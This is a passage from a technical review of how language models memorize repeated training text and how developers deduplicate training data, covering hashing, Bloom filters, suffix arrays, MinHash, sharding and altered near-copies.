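Wei and colleagues also trained six 1B models on 100 billion tokens, with the insertions confined to one half or one quarter of the run. When all the copies fell in the first quarter, the finished model showed almost no memorization of them on the tests. When they all fell in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model that had received the same copies throughout training. In saved versions of the models, the measures of memorization for texts with 256 copies rose as the copies arrived, peaked once the model had seen them all, and then declined as the model forgot them.

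The obvious explanation for the difference between the first-quarter and last-quarter runs is the amount of later training on other text. Spacing cannot explain it, because both runs had the same number of copies at the same spacing. Larger updates late in training cannot explain it either, because weight updates get smaller towards the end of a run.

*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for studying how models change during training, describes earlier work in which researchers expected models to memorize later data more but at first found no such effect in existing models. One possible reason is that copies of heavily repeated text, such as a licence that appears thousands of times, are usually spread across the whole run, so the position of any one copy hardly matters.

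Wei and colleagues suggest that developers put sensitive data early in training. This could help with text that a developer wants to keep, such as books used under licence. It is less useful for private data, because a developer who can find the data to move it can usually delete it instead. It also fails if copies the developer missed appear later in training. The experiment used only 1B-parameter models, and Wei and colleagues say their tests give a lower bound on what a model has memorized, so a stronger attack might recover some of the text that seemed forgotten.

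### Text that occurs once

Some studies report that models can reproduce text that occurs only once in the training data. Huang and colleagues looked for such cases in Pythia 6.9B. Of the memorized sequences they sampled, 94% occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. They went through the remaining 6% by hand and sorted them into four types:

| Type | Share | Why the model can produce it |
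|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The text follows a common form, and the prompt usually supplies the parts that vary |
| Variation | 21% | Other versions of the text differ in spacing, punctuation or wording |
| Induction | 17% | The text continues a pattern, such as a list of numbers in order |
| Composition | 8% | The text combines common phrases in a way that the prompt determines |

In each case, either the count had left out altered copies or the model could already produce the text before training on it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment that removed copies. The researchers chose 1,000 sequences that a version of OLMo 2 had memorized, many of them licences and other boilerplate, and removed every exact copy from the training data. A model trained on the remaining data still completed a significant share of them.

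Huang and colleagues then tested how much a model memorizes from a single exposure. They placed a new passage in one training batch, continued training for 200 steps, and checked the model every ten steps. With 128 examples per batch, the 6.9B model reproduced at most about 12 tokens of the passage, or about 5 when the text was shuffled. Larger batches led to shorter reproduced stretches, and Pythia's original training used 1,024 examples per batch. They conclude that models smaller than 6.9B are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary sequence verbatim after seeing it once. In other experiments, they found that larger and better-trained models memorize more from the same number of exposures, so this conclusion may not hold for today's largest models.

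Even a single copy can have a measurable effect. In the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks. Kandpal and colleagues ran membership tests on generated passages that occurred once in the training data. The tests did little better than chance overall, but the best one correctly identified 10% of these passages at a false positive rate of 0.1%, 100 times as many as guessing would. Some of these passages may also have had altered copies in the training data.

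A model may train several times on a text that occurs only once in its training set. Barmina and colleagues tested Comma, a model with 7 billion weights trained on openly licensed text. They found that 6.6% of its unprompted outputs contained a passage of at least 50 tokens that occurred only once in the training data. Repeated training may explain why this result differs from the finding that such text hardly ever appears. Comma trained on 2 trillion tokens from a data set of about 464 billion, so it went through the data about four times on average. The search also looked only for exact matches, so some of these passages may have had near-copies in the data. An auditor should therefore ask how many times the model trained on a text, counting both copies and epochs.

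### Does redundancy matter more than frequency?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Frequency* that counts don't capture a deeper property of the text, its redundancy. They call a passage redundant if much of it is predictable, and measure this by how unevenly its tokens are distributed. A passage that repeats the same few tokens is highly redundant. They tested about 10,000 Pile sequences on Pythia models, and classified a sequence as memorized if the model reproduced more than half of its two-token combinations.

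About 79% of the memorized sequences had low redundancy. When the researchers inserted, deleted, replaced or shuffled tokens in the prompt, scores for the memorized sequences fell by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while scores for the others fell by 0.01.

These results add less to the evidence from copy counts than they appear to. The 79% would show that models favour low-redundancy text only if the figure for sequences they had not memorized were clearly lower. Sequences that already score close to zero can also barely drop further when the prompt changes. The abstract is inconsistent about the direction of the effect, reporting that most memorized text has low redundancy but concluding that more redundant text is more memorable. Frequency in the study's main comparison measures how common individual tokens are, not how many copies a passage has. The study is a reminder that passages with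 equal counts can behave differently, but it doesn't give a developer a reliable way to predict which ones a model will memorize.

### Why the curve is so steep

Kandpal and colleagues expected a text with twice as many copies in the training data to appear about twice as often in a model's output. The increase was steeper than that, and they did not explain why. Later experiments have partly explained it.

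Forgetting between copies is the best-supported part of the explanation, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how it could produce a steep curve. If each copy adds 1 to the natural logarithm of a passage's probability, and half of the accumulated gain fades before the next copy, the gain just after each copy settles at 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. The passage is then e² ≈ 7 times as probable as with no copies. If the copies arrive ten times as often, only about 7% of the gain fades between them, so it settles at about 15, and the passage becomes roughly 3 million times as probable as with no copies. The true rise is much smaller, because in a real model the gains shrink as the text becomes easier to predict. But for the same reason as in the calculation, copies that arrive before the last gain has faded can raise a passage's probability far more than the same number spread out.

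Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked for this overwriting inside Pythia. They split the effect of a training update on a passage's loss into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the passage) × (size of the update) × (alignment)

Alignment ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive if the update makes the passage more probable, negative if less probable, and zero if it has no effect. In Pythia 1B, updates from other training text had negative alignment with memorized passages that occurred more than five times. For those that occurred five times or fewer, the average was about zero. The researchers conclude that repeated passages stay memorized because their copies counter the overwriting caused by other training, while a few rare passages stay memorized because other training doesn't overwrite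 them.

This fits the Hubble timing results, but it is weaker evidence. Eichin and colleagues studied only 32 passages in each group, and estimated the updates from saved versions of the model instead of recording the original updates. Passages with many copies that the model had not memorized also had an alignment of about zero. The overwriting could therefore be a consequence of memorization, since a passage's probability can fall further when it is unusually high. The rare passages may also have had altered copies that the count missed, as in the cases that Huang and colleagues examined.

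Another possible explanation is that small gains on each token multiply across a passage. If this were the main cause, longer passages, which have more tokens, should have much steeper curves, but Kandpal and colleagues found nearly the same shape at every length they tried. Extra copies may instead help mainly with the first few tokens, after which the rest follows almost automatically, but their experiment did not test that.

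It is also unknown how much of the slope comes from predictable text and uncounted altered copies. Hubble's random insertion removes both problems, and its results establish that extra copies cause memorization. But Wei and colleagues scored given texts or prompted the models rather than letting them write freely, so the thousandfold figure still rests on observational data from models with at most 1.5 billion weights. Measuring how often the Hubble models write the inserted texts without a prompt would show whether the slope of 3 holds.

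## Finding and removing exact and near-identical documents

Comparing every pair of documents would be the most thorough way to find copies, but web collections are far too large for it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes deduplicating a collection of 38.7 billion web pages. Checking every pair in that collection would take more than 20,000 years at a billion comparisons per second. Practical methods therefore use shortcuts, each of which misses certain copies.

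### The steps in order

Most deduplication programs follow the same six steps:

1. Normalise the text, so that trivial differences such as capital letters do not hide a match.
2. Choose the unit to compare: a document, a paragraph, or any long enough run of text (a substring).
3. Find the units that match.
4. Group the matches, so that ten copies of a page form one cluster instead of 45 separate pairs.
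5. Choose which copy in each cluster to keep.
6. Record what the program removed and what it matched.

The first step determines which texts count as identical. CCNet, a pipeline Meta used to prepare data for its Llama models, converts text to lower case and removes special characters (*LSHBloom*, 2024). Wang, Wang and colleagues at Tencent also replace dates, prices and other numbers with a placeholder, so two pages from the same template match even if their prices differ (*Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2026). They leave numbers in code unchanged because a different number can change what a program does.

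Under the placeholder rule, Marta's notice would match an otherwise identical notice with someone else's telephone number. A program should therefore use the normalised text only to find matches and keep the original wording for everything else, as Wang and colleagues do.

### Hashing whole documents

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, while changing a single character gives an unrelated one. To find exact copies, a program calculates a hash for every document and sorts the documents by hash, which puts identical ones next to each other.

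The hash has to be long enough to avoid accidental matches. With 64-bit hashes, 38.7 billion different documents would produce about 40 false matches. The OLMo 3 team used 128-bit hashes, which make a false match practically impossible. They removed exact copies within each of 104 web snapshots published by the nonprofit Common Crawl, then across all of them. This step took little compute and removed about two thirds of the documents, leaving 12.8 billion.

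Document hashing misses any copy that differs by even one character. The output still contains pages that look the same to a reader but differ in a date, visitor count or stray space. Marta's notice with the *Orrin Gazette* header has a different hash from the notice alone, so both would stay.

### Bloom filters and their false positives

Storing billions of hashes takes a lot of memory. A Bloom filter uses less because it stores only a long row of bits that all start at 0. When a document arrives, several hash functions each pick one position in the row. If any of those bits is 0, the document is definitely new, and the program keeps it and sets those bits to 1. If all of them are already 1, the program discards the document as a copy.

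Sometimes that is a mistake, because several other documents may have set those bits between them. For a filter with m bits, n stored documents and k hash functions, the chance of such a false positive is about:

false positive rate ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

A Bloom filter with ten bits per document and seven hash functions has a false-positive rate of 0.8%, meaning it mistakes that share of new documents for duplicates. For a billion documents, it needs 1.25 gigabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for their 128-bit hashes. If the developer plans for a billion documents but two billion arrive, the rate reaches about 14% by the end, so an unexplained rise in removals late in a run is a warning sign. The developer can check by sampling the removed documents and searching for their supposed copies, which won't exist for documents removed by mistake.

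These errors remove unique text but do not leave extra copies, so they affect data quality more than privacy. *Dolma* (2024) describes using Bloom filters in three rounds on an earlier training set for the OLMo models. The first round kept one page per web address and removed 53.2% of documents. The second removed exact copies at different addresses, which were 14.9% of the remaining documents. The third removed 18.7% of paragraphs, such as the byline under every article by the same author. The developers left paragraphs until last because removing them can disrupt later analysis of the content.

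A badly chosen unit of comparison can make the filter miss many duplicates. RealNews's creators ran a Bloom filter on only the first 100 characters of each article in their news collection. One Reuters story about motorcycles remained in the data twice because one copy began with a photo caption. Lee and colleagues later found that more than 13% of the articles had near-duplicates.

### Suffix arrays and repeated passages

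Hashing whole documents cannot find a paragraph that recurs on otherwise different pages. Hashing individual paragraphs finds it only if every copy begins and ends at the same point. A suffix array can find a repeated passage wherever it starts.

A suffix is the part of a text from a given position to the end. The word "banana" has six suffixes, one starting at each letter. The table lists them in alphabetical order.

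| Suffix | Starts at letter | Opening shared with the suffix above |
|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | |
| ana | 4 | a |
| anana | 2 | ana |
| banana | 1 | none |
| na | 5 | none |
| nana | 3 | na |

The suffix array lists the starting positions in this order: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Sorting puts suffixes with the same opening next to each other, so a program can find every repeated substring by comparing neighbours. Here it finds "ana" at letters 4 and 2, and "na" at letters 5 and 3.

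Lee and colleagues joined all the documents in a data set into one long sequence, sorted its suffixes, and looked for neighbouring suffixes that began with the same 50 or more tokens. They chose this limit by checking how often shorter passages recur. Matches of fewer than ten tokens were common in ordinary language, but a manual check of 25-token matches found no accidental ones, so they doubled that length to be safe.

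Cutting out repeated passages can damage the documents that contain them, because the passages rarely start and end at sentence boundaries. One passage that occurs 5,358 times in C4 begins "is a great place to begin your search" and stops partway through a later sentence. Removing it leaves each page with one sentence that breaks off and another that starts in the middle. Lee and colleagues warn that removing repeated text can also delete the credit to an author while leaving the author's words.

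*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) compares cutting repeated passages with two alternatives. One is to drop the whole document if repeats make up too much of it. The other, masking, leaves the passage in place so the surrounding text stays readable, but does not train the model to predict it.

To remove repeated fragments, the OLMo 3 team searched for repeated strings of at least 500 bytes, roughly 100 tokens of English. If a stretch of text began and ended with such strings, and they covered at least 80% of it, the team removed the whole stretch, including any short unique pieces in between. This step removed 14% of the remaining text.

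Substring removal can miss short private details, even when they are repeated often. Marta's notice is well below the 50-token and 500-byte thresholds. Even if a thousand different pages quoted it, neither rule would remove it unless some of the surrounding text was repeated too.

### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

To find near-duplicates, a program needs to measure how much two documents overlap. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of word sequences the documents share divided by the number found in either. Marta's notice has 16 words, so it contains 12 overlapping sequences of five words. The version with the four-word *Gazette* header contains 16 sequences, including the original 12. The two versions' similarity is therefore 12/16, or 0.75.

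MinHash estimates this similarity from short summaries of the documents. Locality-sensitive hashing then uses the summaries to find likely matches without comparing every pair. *LSHBloom* lists GPT-3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 among the models whose developers used MinHash. It works like this:

1. Split each document into overlapping sequences of five words.
2. Apply a hash function to every sequence and keep only the smallest result.
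3. Repeat this with many different hash functions. The list of smallest results is the document's signature.
4. Divide the signature into r bands of b numbers each.
5. Treat two documents as a possible match if they agree on all b numbers in at least one band.

The second step works because a hash function effectively puts the sequences in random order, so each sequence that occurs in either document is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The numbers kept for the two documents match if that sequence occurs in both, and differ otherwise. So the chance of a match is the share of these sequences that occur in both documents, which is their Jaccard similarity, s.

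All b numbers in a band agree with probability s^b. The chance that none of the r bands agrees is (1 − s^b)^r, so the chance that the program flags the pair is:

P = 1 − (1 − s^b)^r

Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 numbers each. Two documents with a similarity of 0.8 have a 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, chance of matching in any one band, but a 99.5% chance of matching in at least one of the 450. The chance of at least one match falls to about 30% at a similarity of 0.7 and to under 2% at 0.6.

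Later projects use much shorter signatures. The OLMo 3 team used 26 bands of 11. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web data set, uses 14 bands of 8, as the earlier FineWeb data set did. The table shows the formula's result for each.

| Jaccard similarity | 450 bands of 20 (9,000 numbers) | 26 bands of 11 (286 numbers) | 14 bands of 8 (112 numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
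| 0.8 | 99.5% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| 0.7 | 30.2% | 40.5% | 56.4% |
| 0.6 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 21.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 1.3% | 5.3% |

Shorter signatures save memory and computing time, but they separate similar from dissimilar documents less sharply. They miss 8% to 10% of pairs at a similarity of 0.8 and flag far more pairs at 0.6. These figures are for single pairs. A page with many copies has more chances to match, and one match is enough to put it in a cluster.

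A similarity threshold such as 0.8 means little without the length of the word sequences being compared. Suppose someone changes ten scattered words on a 400-word page. The two versions have a similarity of about 0.78 with five-word sequences, but only about 0.50 with the 13-word sequences that *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) uses, because each changed word alters 13 sequences instead of five.

Document length also affects similarity. The *Gazette* header lowers the similarity of Marta's short notice to 0.75, but the same header would leave a 400-word page at 0.99. MinHash therefore tends to leave short copies with different headers in place.

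### Checking the matches and forming clusters

MinHash only produces candidates, and some of them are wrong. Lee and colleagues calculated the true Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair. If it was above 0.8, they also calculated the edit similarity:

edit similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

To count as duplicates, a pair also needed an edit similarity above 0.8, where an edit is the insertion, deletion or replacement of one token. Two advertisements in C4 for parking near restaurants scored almost exactly 0.8. They were identical except for the restaurants' names and a few other words. Pages from the same template that differed slightly more would have stayed in the data.

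The edit check prevents the removal of documents that share many phrases but are otherwise different, but it can also miss real copies. If a website swaps the two halves of an article, nearly all the five-word sequences stay the same, so the Jaccard similarity is close to 1. However, turning one version into the other means deleting half the text and reinserting it elsewhere, so the edit similarity is close to 0 and both versions stay in the training set. A developer who cares most about memorization could skip the edit check for pairs with a very high Jaccard similarity.

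Some pipelines save computation by estimating similarity from the signatures alone. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which combines web data sets in several languages, accepts a pair if this estimate is at least 0.8. With 112 numbers per signature, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, so pairs just above or below the threshold are often misclassified.

The next step is to group the matches. Programs usually link every pair of matching documents and put all documents connected by links into one cluster. This can join documents that have little in common. Suppose a site updates a page every week and replaces a different ninth of its word sequences each time. Consecutive versions share eight ninths of their sequences, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.8. After nine updates none of the original text is left, but a chain of matches still connects the first version to the tenth.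 A program that keeps one document per cluster would delete nine of the ten versions, including text that appears nowhere else.

Checking each pair more carefully removes false links but does not prevent true links from forming chains. A developer can look for chaining by comparing removed documents with the copy the program kept. If many of these pairs have low similarity, chaining is the likely cause. The program can avoid the problem by deleting only documents that match the kept copy directly, then repeating the process on the documents left in the cluster.

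Checking large clusters also takes a lot of compute. The OLMo 3 team compared every pair in clusters of fewer than 500 documents. For larger clusters, they used a stricter MinHash with 200 bands of 31 numbers. Under these settings, the formula above gives a pair with a similarity of 0.8 only an 18% chance of a direct match. The test is therefore stricter for the most heavily copied pages than for rarer ones, which protects against false matches but may leave more altered copies of popular templates in the data.

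### Duplication in four public data sets

Lee and colleagues applied both of their methods to four English data sets, C4, RealNews, LM1B (single sentences from news commentary) and Wiki-40B (Wikipedia articles).

| Data set | Training documents with a near-duplicate | Training tokens in a repeated 50-token passage | Validation documents with a near-duplicate in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
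| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% | 4.60% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% | 14.35% |
| LM1B | 4.86% | 0.76% | 4.92% |
| Wiki-40B | 0.39% | 2.76% | 0.72% |

As the last column shows, about one in seven RealNews validation documents has a near-duplicate in the training set. This matters for memorization tests that treat validation documents as non-members on the grounds that developers held them back from training.

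Most near-duplicate clusters in C4 were small. About 1.8 million were single pairs, while 280 had more than 5,000 documents. The few very large clusters are more dangerous because memorization rises steeply with the number of copies.

Document matching and substring search remove different text. C4 contains more than 60,000 copies of a 61-word sentence about wedding decorations, which also occurs 61 times in the validation set. Document matching can miss this sentence because the pages it appears on are otherwise different, so their overall similarity can be low. Removing repeated paragraphs would also miss it if the text around it differs. A search for repeated substrings finds it easily.

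Substring matching can miss near-identical documents such as C4's travel pages, which share few unbroken runs of 50 tokens because the details that differ come every few words. Of the documents that MinHash removed from C4, 23% contained no repeated 50-token passage, so substring matching alone would have found nothing in them. It also does badly on LM1B, where 90% of the documents are shorter than 50 tokens and so cannot match even if they are identical.

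Building the suffix array for C4 took just under 12 hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 768 gigabytes of memory, and the array filled 1.5 terabytes. The MinHash run used about 41.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The researchers estimated that training a 1.5-billion-weight model on the smaller data set then saved about 230 kilowatt-hours, more than the deduplication had used.

### How developers deduplicate current training sets

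Recent pipelines mostly combine these same methods, starting with the cheapest. The developers of OLMo 3 removed exact copies first, then near-duplicates, then repeated passages:

| Step | Settings | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | After filters for language and quality | 38.7 billion |
| Exact copies | 128-bit hash, all snapshots together | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicates | MinHash with 26 bands of 11, in 32 separate parts | 9.8 billion |
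| Repeated passages | Suffix arrays, 500 bytes or more, in 56 or 57 separate parts | 9.7 billion |

MinHash would also have found the exact copies, but removing them first made the process much faster. The team published its software, so other developers can run the same steps.

The main text of the OLMo 3 report describes keeping at least one occurrence of each repeated passage, while the appendix describes removing every occurrence. They also differ slightly on the number of parts for the last step, with 57 in the main text and 56 in the appendix, but this hardly matters. Claims like these are worth checking against the code or the data before relying on them.

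In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) describe an open training set built at NVIDIA. They searched for near-duplicates across all 99 Common Crawl snapshots they used, which left 4.4 trillion tokens of original text. They searched for repeated passages only within each eighth of a snapshot, so copies in different pieces would remain. They then added 1.9 trillion tokens of machine-written text, most of it rephrased from documents already in the collection. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) applies the same recipe to eight newer snapshots, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) applies it to three more.

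If a developer adds a new snapshot and removes copies only within it, every unchanged page from an older snapshot can re-enter the collection. Deduplicating the whole collection again avoids this but takes more computation each time. *PUFFER* (2026) is one attempt to match new documents against an existing collection without starting again.

*FineWeb2* deduplicates before most of its filtering, comparing all documents in the same language. Deduplication usually comes last because it takes a lot of computation, and filtering first leaves fewer documents to compare. It came earlier in FineWeb2 so that the developers could test many filters and see the final result of each without running deduplication again.

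*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one deduplication process for all of a model's data sources. It starts with a document hash, then uses MinHash to find likely matches and edit distance to confirm them. The developers wanted a fast process that finds as many copies as possible, and accepted that it would wrongly remove some documents.

*Institutional Books* (2026) compares 1.4 billion paragraphs from scanned books using simhash, which tends to give similar texts similar hashes. Two paragraphs count as duplicates if their 128-bit hashes differ in at most five bits. The program splits each hash into six bands and compares only paragraphs that have an identical band. Five differing bits can fall in at most five bands, so any pair that meets the rule shares at least one band and gets compared. If two versions of a paragraph have hashes that differ in more than five bits,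 the program keeps both. The search fits in 48 gigabytes of memory. The MinHash search in *SlimPajama-DC* needed up to 1.4 terabytes, though it used a different method on a different collection.

All of these methods compare characters or words. A separate technique compares meaning and finds some copies that these methods cannot.

### Copies in separately processed parts

Developers often split a collection into parts, called shards, and search each one separately to save memory. Copies in different shards never meet. Wang and colleagues worked out what this means when a program deletes every occurrence that has a match in its own shard. If a text has C copies and each one lands in one of N shards at random, the expected number left is:

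copies left = C × (1 − 1/N)^(C−1)

If the program instead keeps one copy in each shard, the expected number kept is N × [1 − (1 − 1/N)^C]. The table applies both formulas to 32 shards.

| Copies at the start | Left if the program keeps one per shard | Left if it deletes every match in a shard |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 30.7 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 32 | about 0 |

Deduplicating each shard separately prevents the worst repetition but has little effect on texts with only a few copies. If the OLMo 3 team assigned documents to its 32 shards at random, both members of a near-duplicate pair would survive about 97% of the time, and an average of nearly nine documents would remain from a group of ten. Exact copies would not remain, because the team searched for those across the whole collection. Real results can be better or worse, depending on whether the developer puts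 similar pages in the same shard.

Su and colleagues report that roughly 80% of the text in two widely used data sets, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, still consisted of near-duplicates after near-duplicate removal had been run separately within parts of each data set. *DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced DCLM, and FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. Only about 1 trillion of DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens were unique.

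In FineWeb this was partly a deliberate choice. Its developers searched each Common Crawl snapshot separately for duplicates, which left 20 trillion tokens. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), they then tried several ways to remove copies across snapshots. Keeping one page per web address would have removed 71.5% of the tokens, and keeping one copy of each repeated line would have removed 77.8%. Models trained on the results performed no better, so the developers left the copies in. Model performance does not show whether the remaining copies make the data easier to extract.

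Deduplication that compares only whole documents leaves boilerplate behind, even when it covers the whole collection. Wang and colleagues ran MinHash across an entire web collection and then counted repeated lines in what was left. Only 54.2% of the text was in lines that occurred once, and 11.1% was in lines that occurred more than 20 times. The most frequent lines were mainly page templates, menus, copyright notices and advertisements. When they split the text into sentences instead, the share occurring more than 20 times rose to 16.7%.

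Auditors can check the finished data for both problems. Counting the most frequent lines shows how much boilerplate remains. To find copies that sharding missed, an auditor can pick a few thousand documents at random and search the entire collection for matches to each one. Searching only within the sample would find almost nothing, because a 1% sample has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including both members of a given pair.

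### Which copy to keep, and what to record

The choice of which copy to keep doesn't affect the text when the copies are exact, but with near-duplicates it can determine whether private information stays in the training set. Suppose an old version of a page contains Marta's number, which the newsletter has since deleted. The two versions are almost identical, so a program will put them in one cluster. The OLMo 3 team kept the most recent version, which would remove the number here. The Beam developers ranked documents by source and quality, so their process could keep either version. A developer concerned with privacy could add a rule to keep the version with less personal data.

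Some developers reintroduce repetition after deduplication. The OLMo 3 team repeated the highest-quality pages in its deduplicated web data up to about seven times in the training mix. *FineWeb2* and *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese pages, use a method called rehydration, which repeats a document according to the size of its original cluster. *Fine PT-PT Web* gives higher weights to documents from larger clusters, with a cap for very large clusters because those are often spam or boilerplate. Developers can ignore the weights, but if they apply them, texts that were copied often on the web are again among those the model trains on most. An auditor should therefore ask for counts from the final training mix as well as from the deduplicated collection.

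The software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* can also keep every document and label it with its cluster and the cluster's size. This takes more storage, but it lets a developer change the rules later without repeating the search. It also preserves the original number of copies, which auditors need to test the texts that were repeated most.

If the developer deletes the copies, the record should list each removed document's address, the method that removed it, the copy that remained and their similarity. For a deleted passage, it should also give the passage's position in the document. The record does not need to contain the removed text, and storing it would create another copy of any private information in it. If Marta later asks the developer to delete her notice, the developer can look up the page she names in the record and find the near-identical version still in the training set.

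## Altered passages that survive deduplication

Changing a few words in a passage can hide it from a deduplication program while barely reducing how well a language model memorizes it. MinHash compares whole documents and substring removal needs long runs of identical text, so both can miss a paragraph that recurs with a few words changed on otherwise different pages. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measures how much these fuzzy duplicates add to memorization and how many remain in a deduplicated training set. It uses the term "mosaic memory" because a model can piece together a passage from several imperfect copies.

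### What an altered copy is worth

The researchers used Llama 2 7B to write 200 canaries of exactly 100 tokens each. They randomly assigned half to the training data and kept the rest as non-members. For each training canary, they inserted the original and nine altered copies at random places in a public-domain book. They then trained an existing model for one epoch on 100 such books, about 8.8 million tokens, and ran a membership test on the original canaries. The test compared the model's loss on each canary with Llama 2's loss, to account for some passages being more predictable than others.

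They repeated the experiment with one to ten exact copies of each canary, which showed how many exact copies would produce the same AUC as the altered set. The exact duplicate equivalent, ρ, expresses the result per altered copy:

ρ = (equivalent number of exact copies − 1) / (number of versions − 1)

The formula subtracts 1 from both numbers because every set includes the original. In one run with GPT-Neo 1.3B, the original plus nine copies with ten tokens replaced had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies. This gives ρ = 5.36 / 9, or about 0.60. A value of 1 means an altered copy adds as much as an exact one, and 0 means it adds nothing.

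The study covered four models with roughly 1 to 3 billion weights: GPT-Neo 1.3B, Gemma-2B, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. With 10% of the tokens replaced, ρ averaged between 0.60 and 0.65, so two such copies together add more than one exact copy does. With half the tokens replaced, ρ was still between 0.13 and 0.19. The learning rate strongly affected the AUC but hardly changed ρ. With 20 tokens replaced, ρ was about 0.45 on each of three membership tests.

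The table shows results for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

| Change to the 100-token passage | ρ |
|---|---|
| 1 token replaced | 0.90 |
| 5 tokens replaced | 0.78 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| 20 tokens replaced | 0.45 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| 1 random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 random tokens inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.70 |
| 1 random token inserted between all tokens | 0.21 |
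| Blocks reordered, reversing the order of 10% of token pairs | 0.53 |
| Blocks of 10 reordered, reversing the order of 50% of token pairs | 0.44 |

Inserting random tokens between 20-token blocks of a passage reduces memorization surprisingly little, leaving ρ at 0.83. The intact blocks explain part of this, since scattering them separately through the training data gave a ρ of 0.48. The difference shows that the model also learned how the blocks fit together, despite the random tokens between them. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the model's attention mechanism, which relates tokens to others elsewhere in the text, learns to ignore the noise, but they did not test this.

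Memorization is more sensitive to order. Reversing a tenth of the token pairs cut ρ almost in half. Heavily shuffled copies still added more to memorization than their separate pieces did. With blocks of ten tokens and half the pairs reversed, ρ was 0.44, compared with 0.31 when the researchers scattered the blocks through the data.

### Shared words or shared meaning

In the main experiment, another language model suggested replacement tokens that fitted the sentence. Using random tokens instead, which often made the sentence nonsense, lowered ρ for ten replacements from 0.65 to 0.54. With 15 fitting replacements, ρ was slightly lower still, at 0.52. Replacing five more tokens therefore reduced memorization at least as much as choosing the ten replacements at random. Results were also similar for canaries that were close to gibberish to begin with.

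The researchers then asked three chat models to paraphrase the canaries. The table compares these paraphrases with copies in which random tokens replaced some of the original tokens. The last column gives the average number of the canary's 97 four-token sequences that also appear in the altered copy.

| Altered copy | ρ | Shared four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 | 7.7 |
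| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 15.5 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 | 29.4 |
| 25 random replacements | 0.29 | 32.8 |
| 15 random replacements | 0.43 | 52.7 |

Paraphrases that shared more wording with the original increased its memorization more. Copies with 15 tokens replaced at random increased it more than any of the paraphrases did, even though the replacements badly damaged the meaning. The researchers conclude that memorization is more closely tied to shared tokens than to shared meaning.

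Meaning may still play a small part. GPT-4o's paraphrases had a higher ρ than the copies with 25 random replacements, although they shared slightly fewer sequences with the original. But the overlap varied widely among the paraphrases, so a few near-copies could explain the difference. The researchers caution that the balance may differ in larger models trained from scratch, and there is some evidence that larger models respond more to meaning.

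The membership test scored only the original wording, so a low ρ for paraphrases does not mean that the model failed to learn the information in them, such as a telephone number.

### Altered copies in a deduplicated data set

SlimPajama is a public training set of 627 billion tokens, left after deduplication removed almost half of the original data. The deduplication removed documents whose Jaccard similarity, based on 13-token sequences, was above 0.8. This measure works poorly for passages with scattered changes. If someone replaces ten random tokens in a 100-token passage, only about 20 of its 88 sequences of 13 tokens stay intact, and the similarity between the two versions falls to about 0.13. But the altered copy still has a ρ of about 0.65.

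Shilov and colleagues picked 100 passages that each had about 1,000 exact copies in SlimPajama. They moved a 100-token window through 5% of the shuffled data, one token at a time, looking for close matches by edit distance, then scaled the counts up to the whole data set. The methods section makes clear that they counted edits in tokens, although the main text describes the edits as changes to single characters.

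On average, each passage had about 3,000 altered copies within 10 edits, 4,000 within 14 and more than 20,000 within 50. The researchers put ρ at between 0.6 and 1 for copies within 14 edits, so those 4,000 would have the same effect as 2,400 to 4,000 more exact copies. Counting only exact copies would give 1,000 for a passage whose effective number of copies is between 3,400 and 5,000. This assumes that the contributions of thousands of altered copies add up as those of nine do, which nobody has tested.

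Many of the altered copies come from ordinary templates and reposts. Wikipedia articles about French communes, for example, repeat the same text with the name and a few details changed. The altered copies also include nearly identical book excerpts and software licences with small formatting differences.

To check whether their artificial edits were realistic, they repeated the membership experiment with 50 of the real passages and their altered copies. They found a ρ of 0.71 for copies with 1 to 10 edits, 0.67 for 21 to 30, and 0.32 for 41 to 50. The 0.67 is much higher than the 0.40 they found for 25 replaced tokens in the artificial passages. One likely reason is that real changes are often bunched together, which leaves longer stretches of the original intact.

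Earlier studies that counted only exact copies also underestimated how often some passages were repeated. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) examined 2,000 passages that occurred between 32 and 1,024 times in the Pile. Almost 30% had at least one other version with no more than four of 100 tokens replaced. For 10% of the passages, these versions outnumbered the exact copies, so an exact count would miss more than half of the copies a model trained on. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers searched only among passages that occurred at least twice and used a version of the Pile that lacked about a fifth of the original data.

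### What shorter matches would remove

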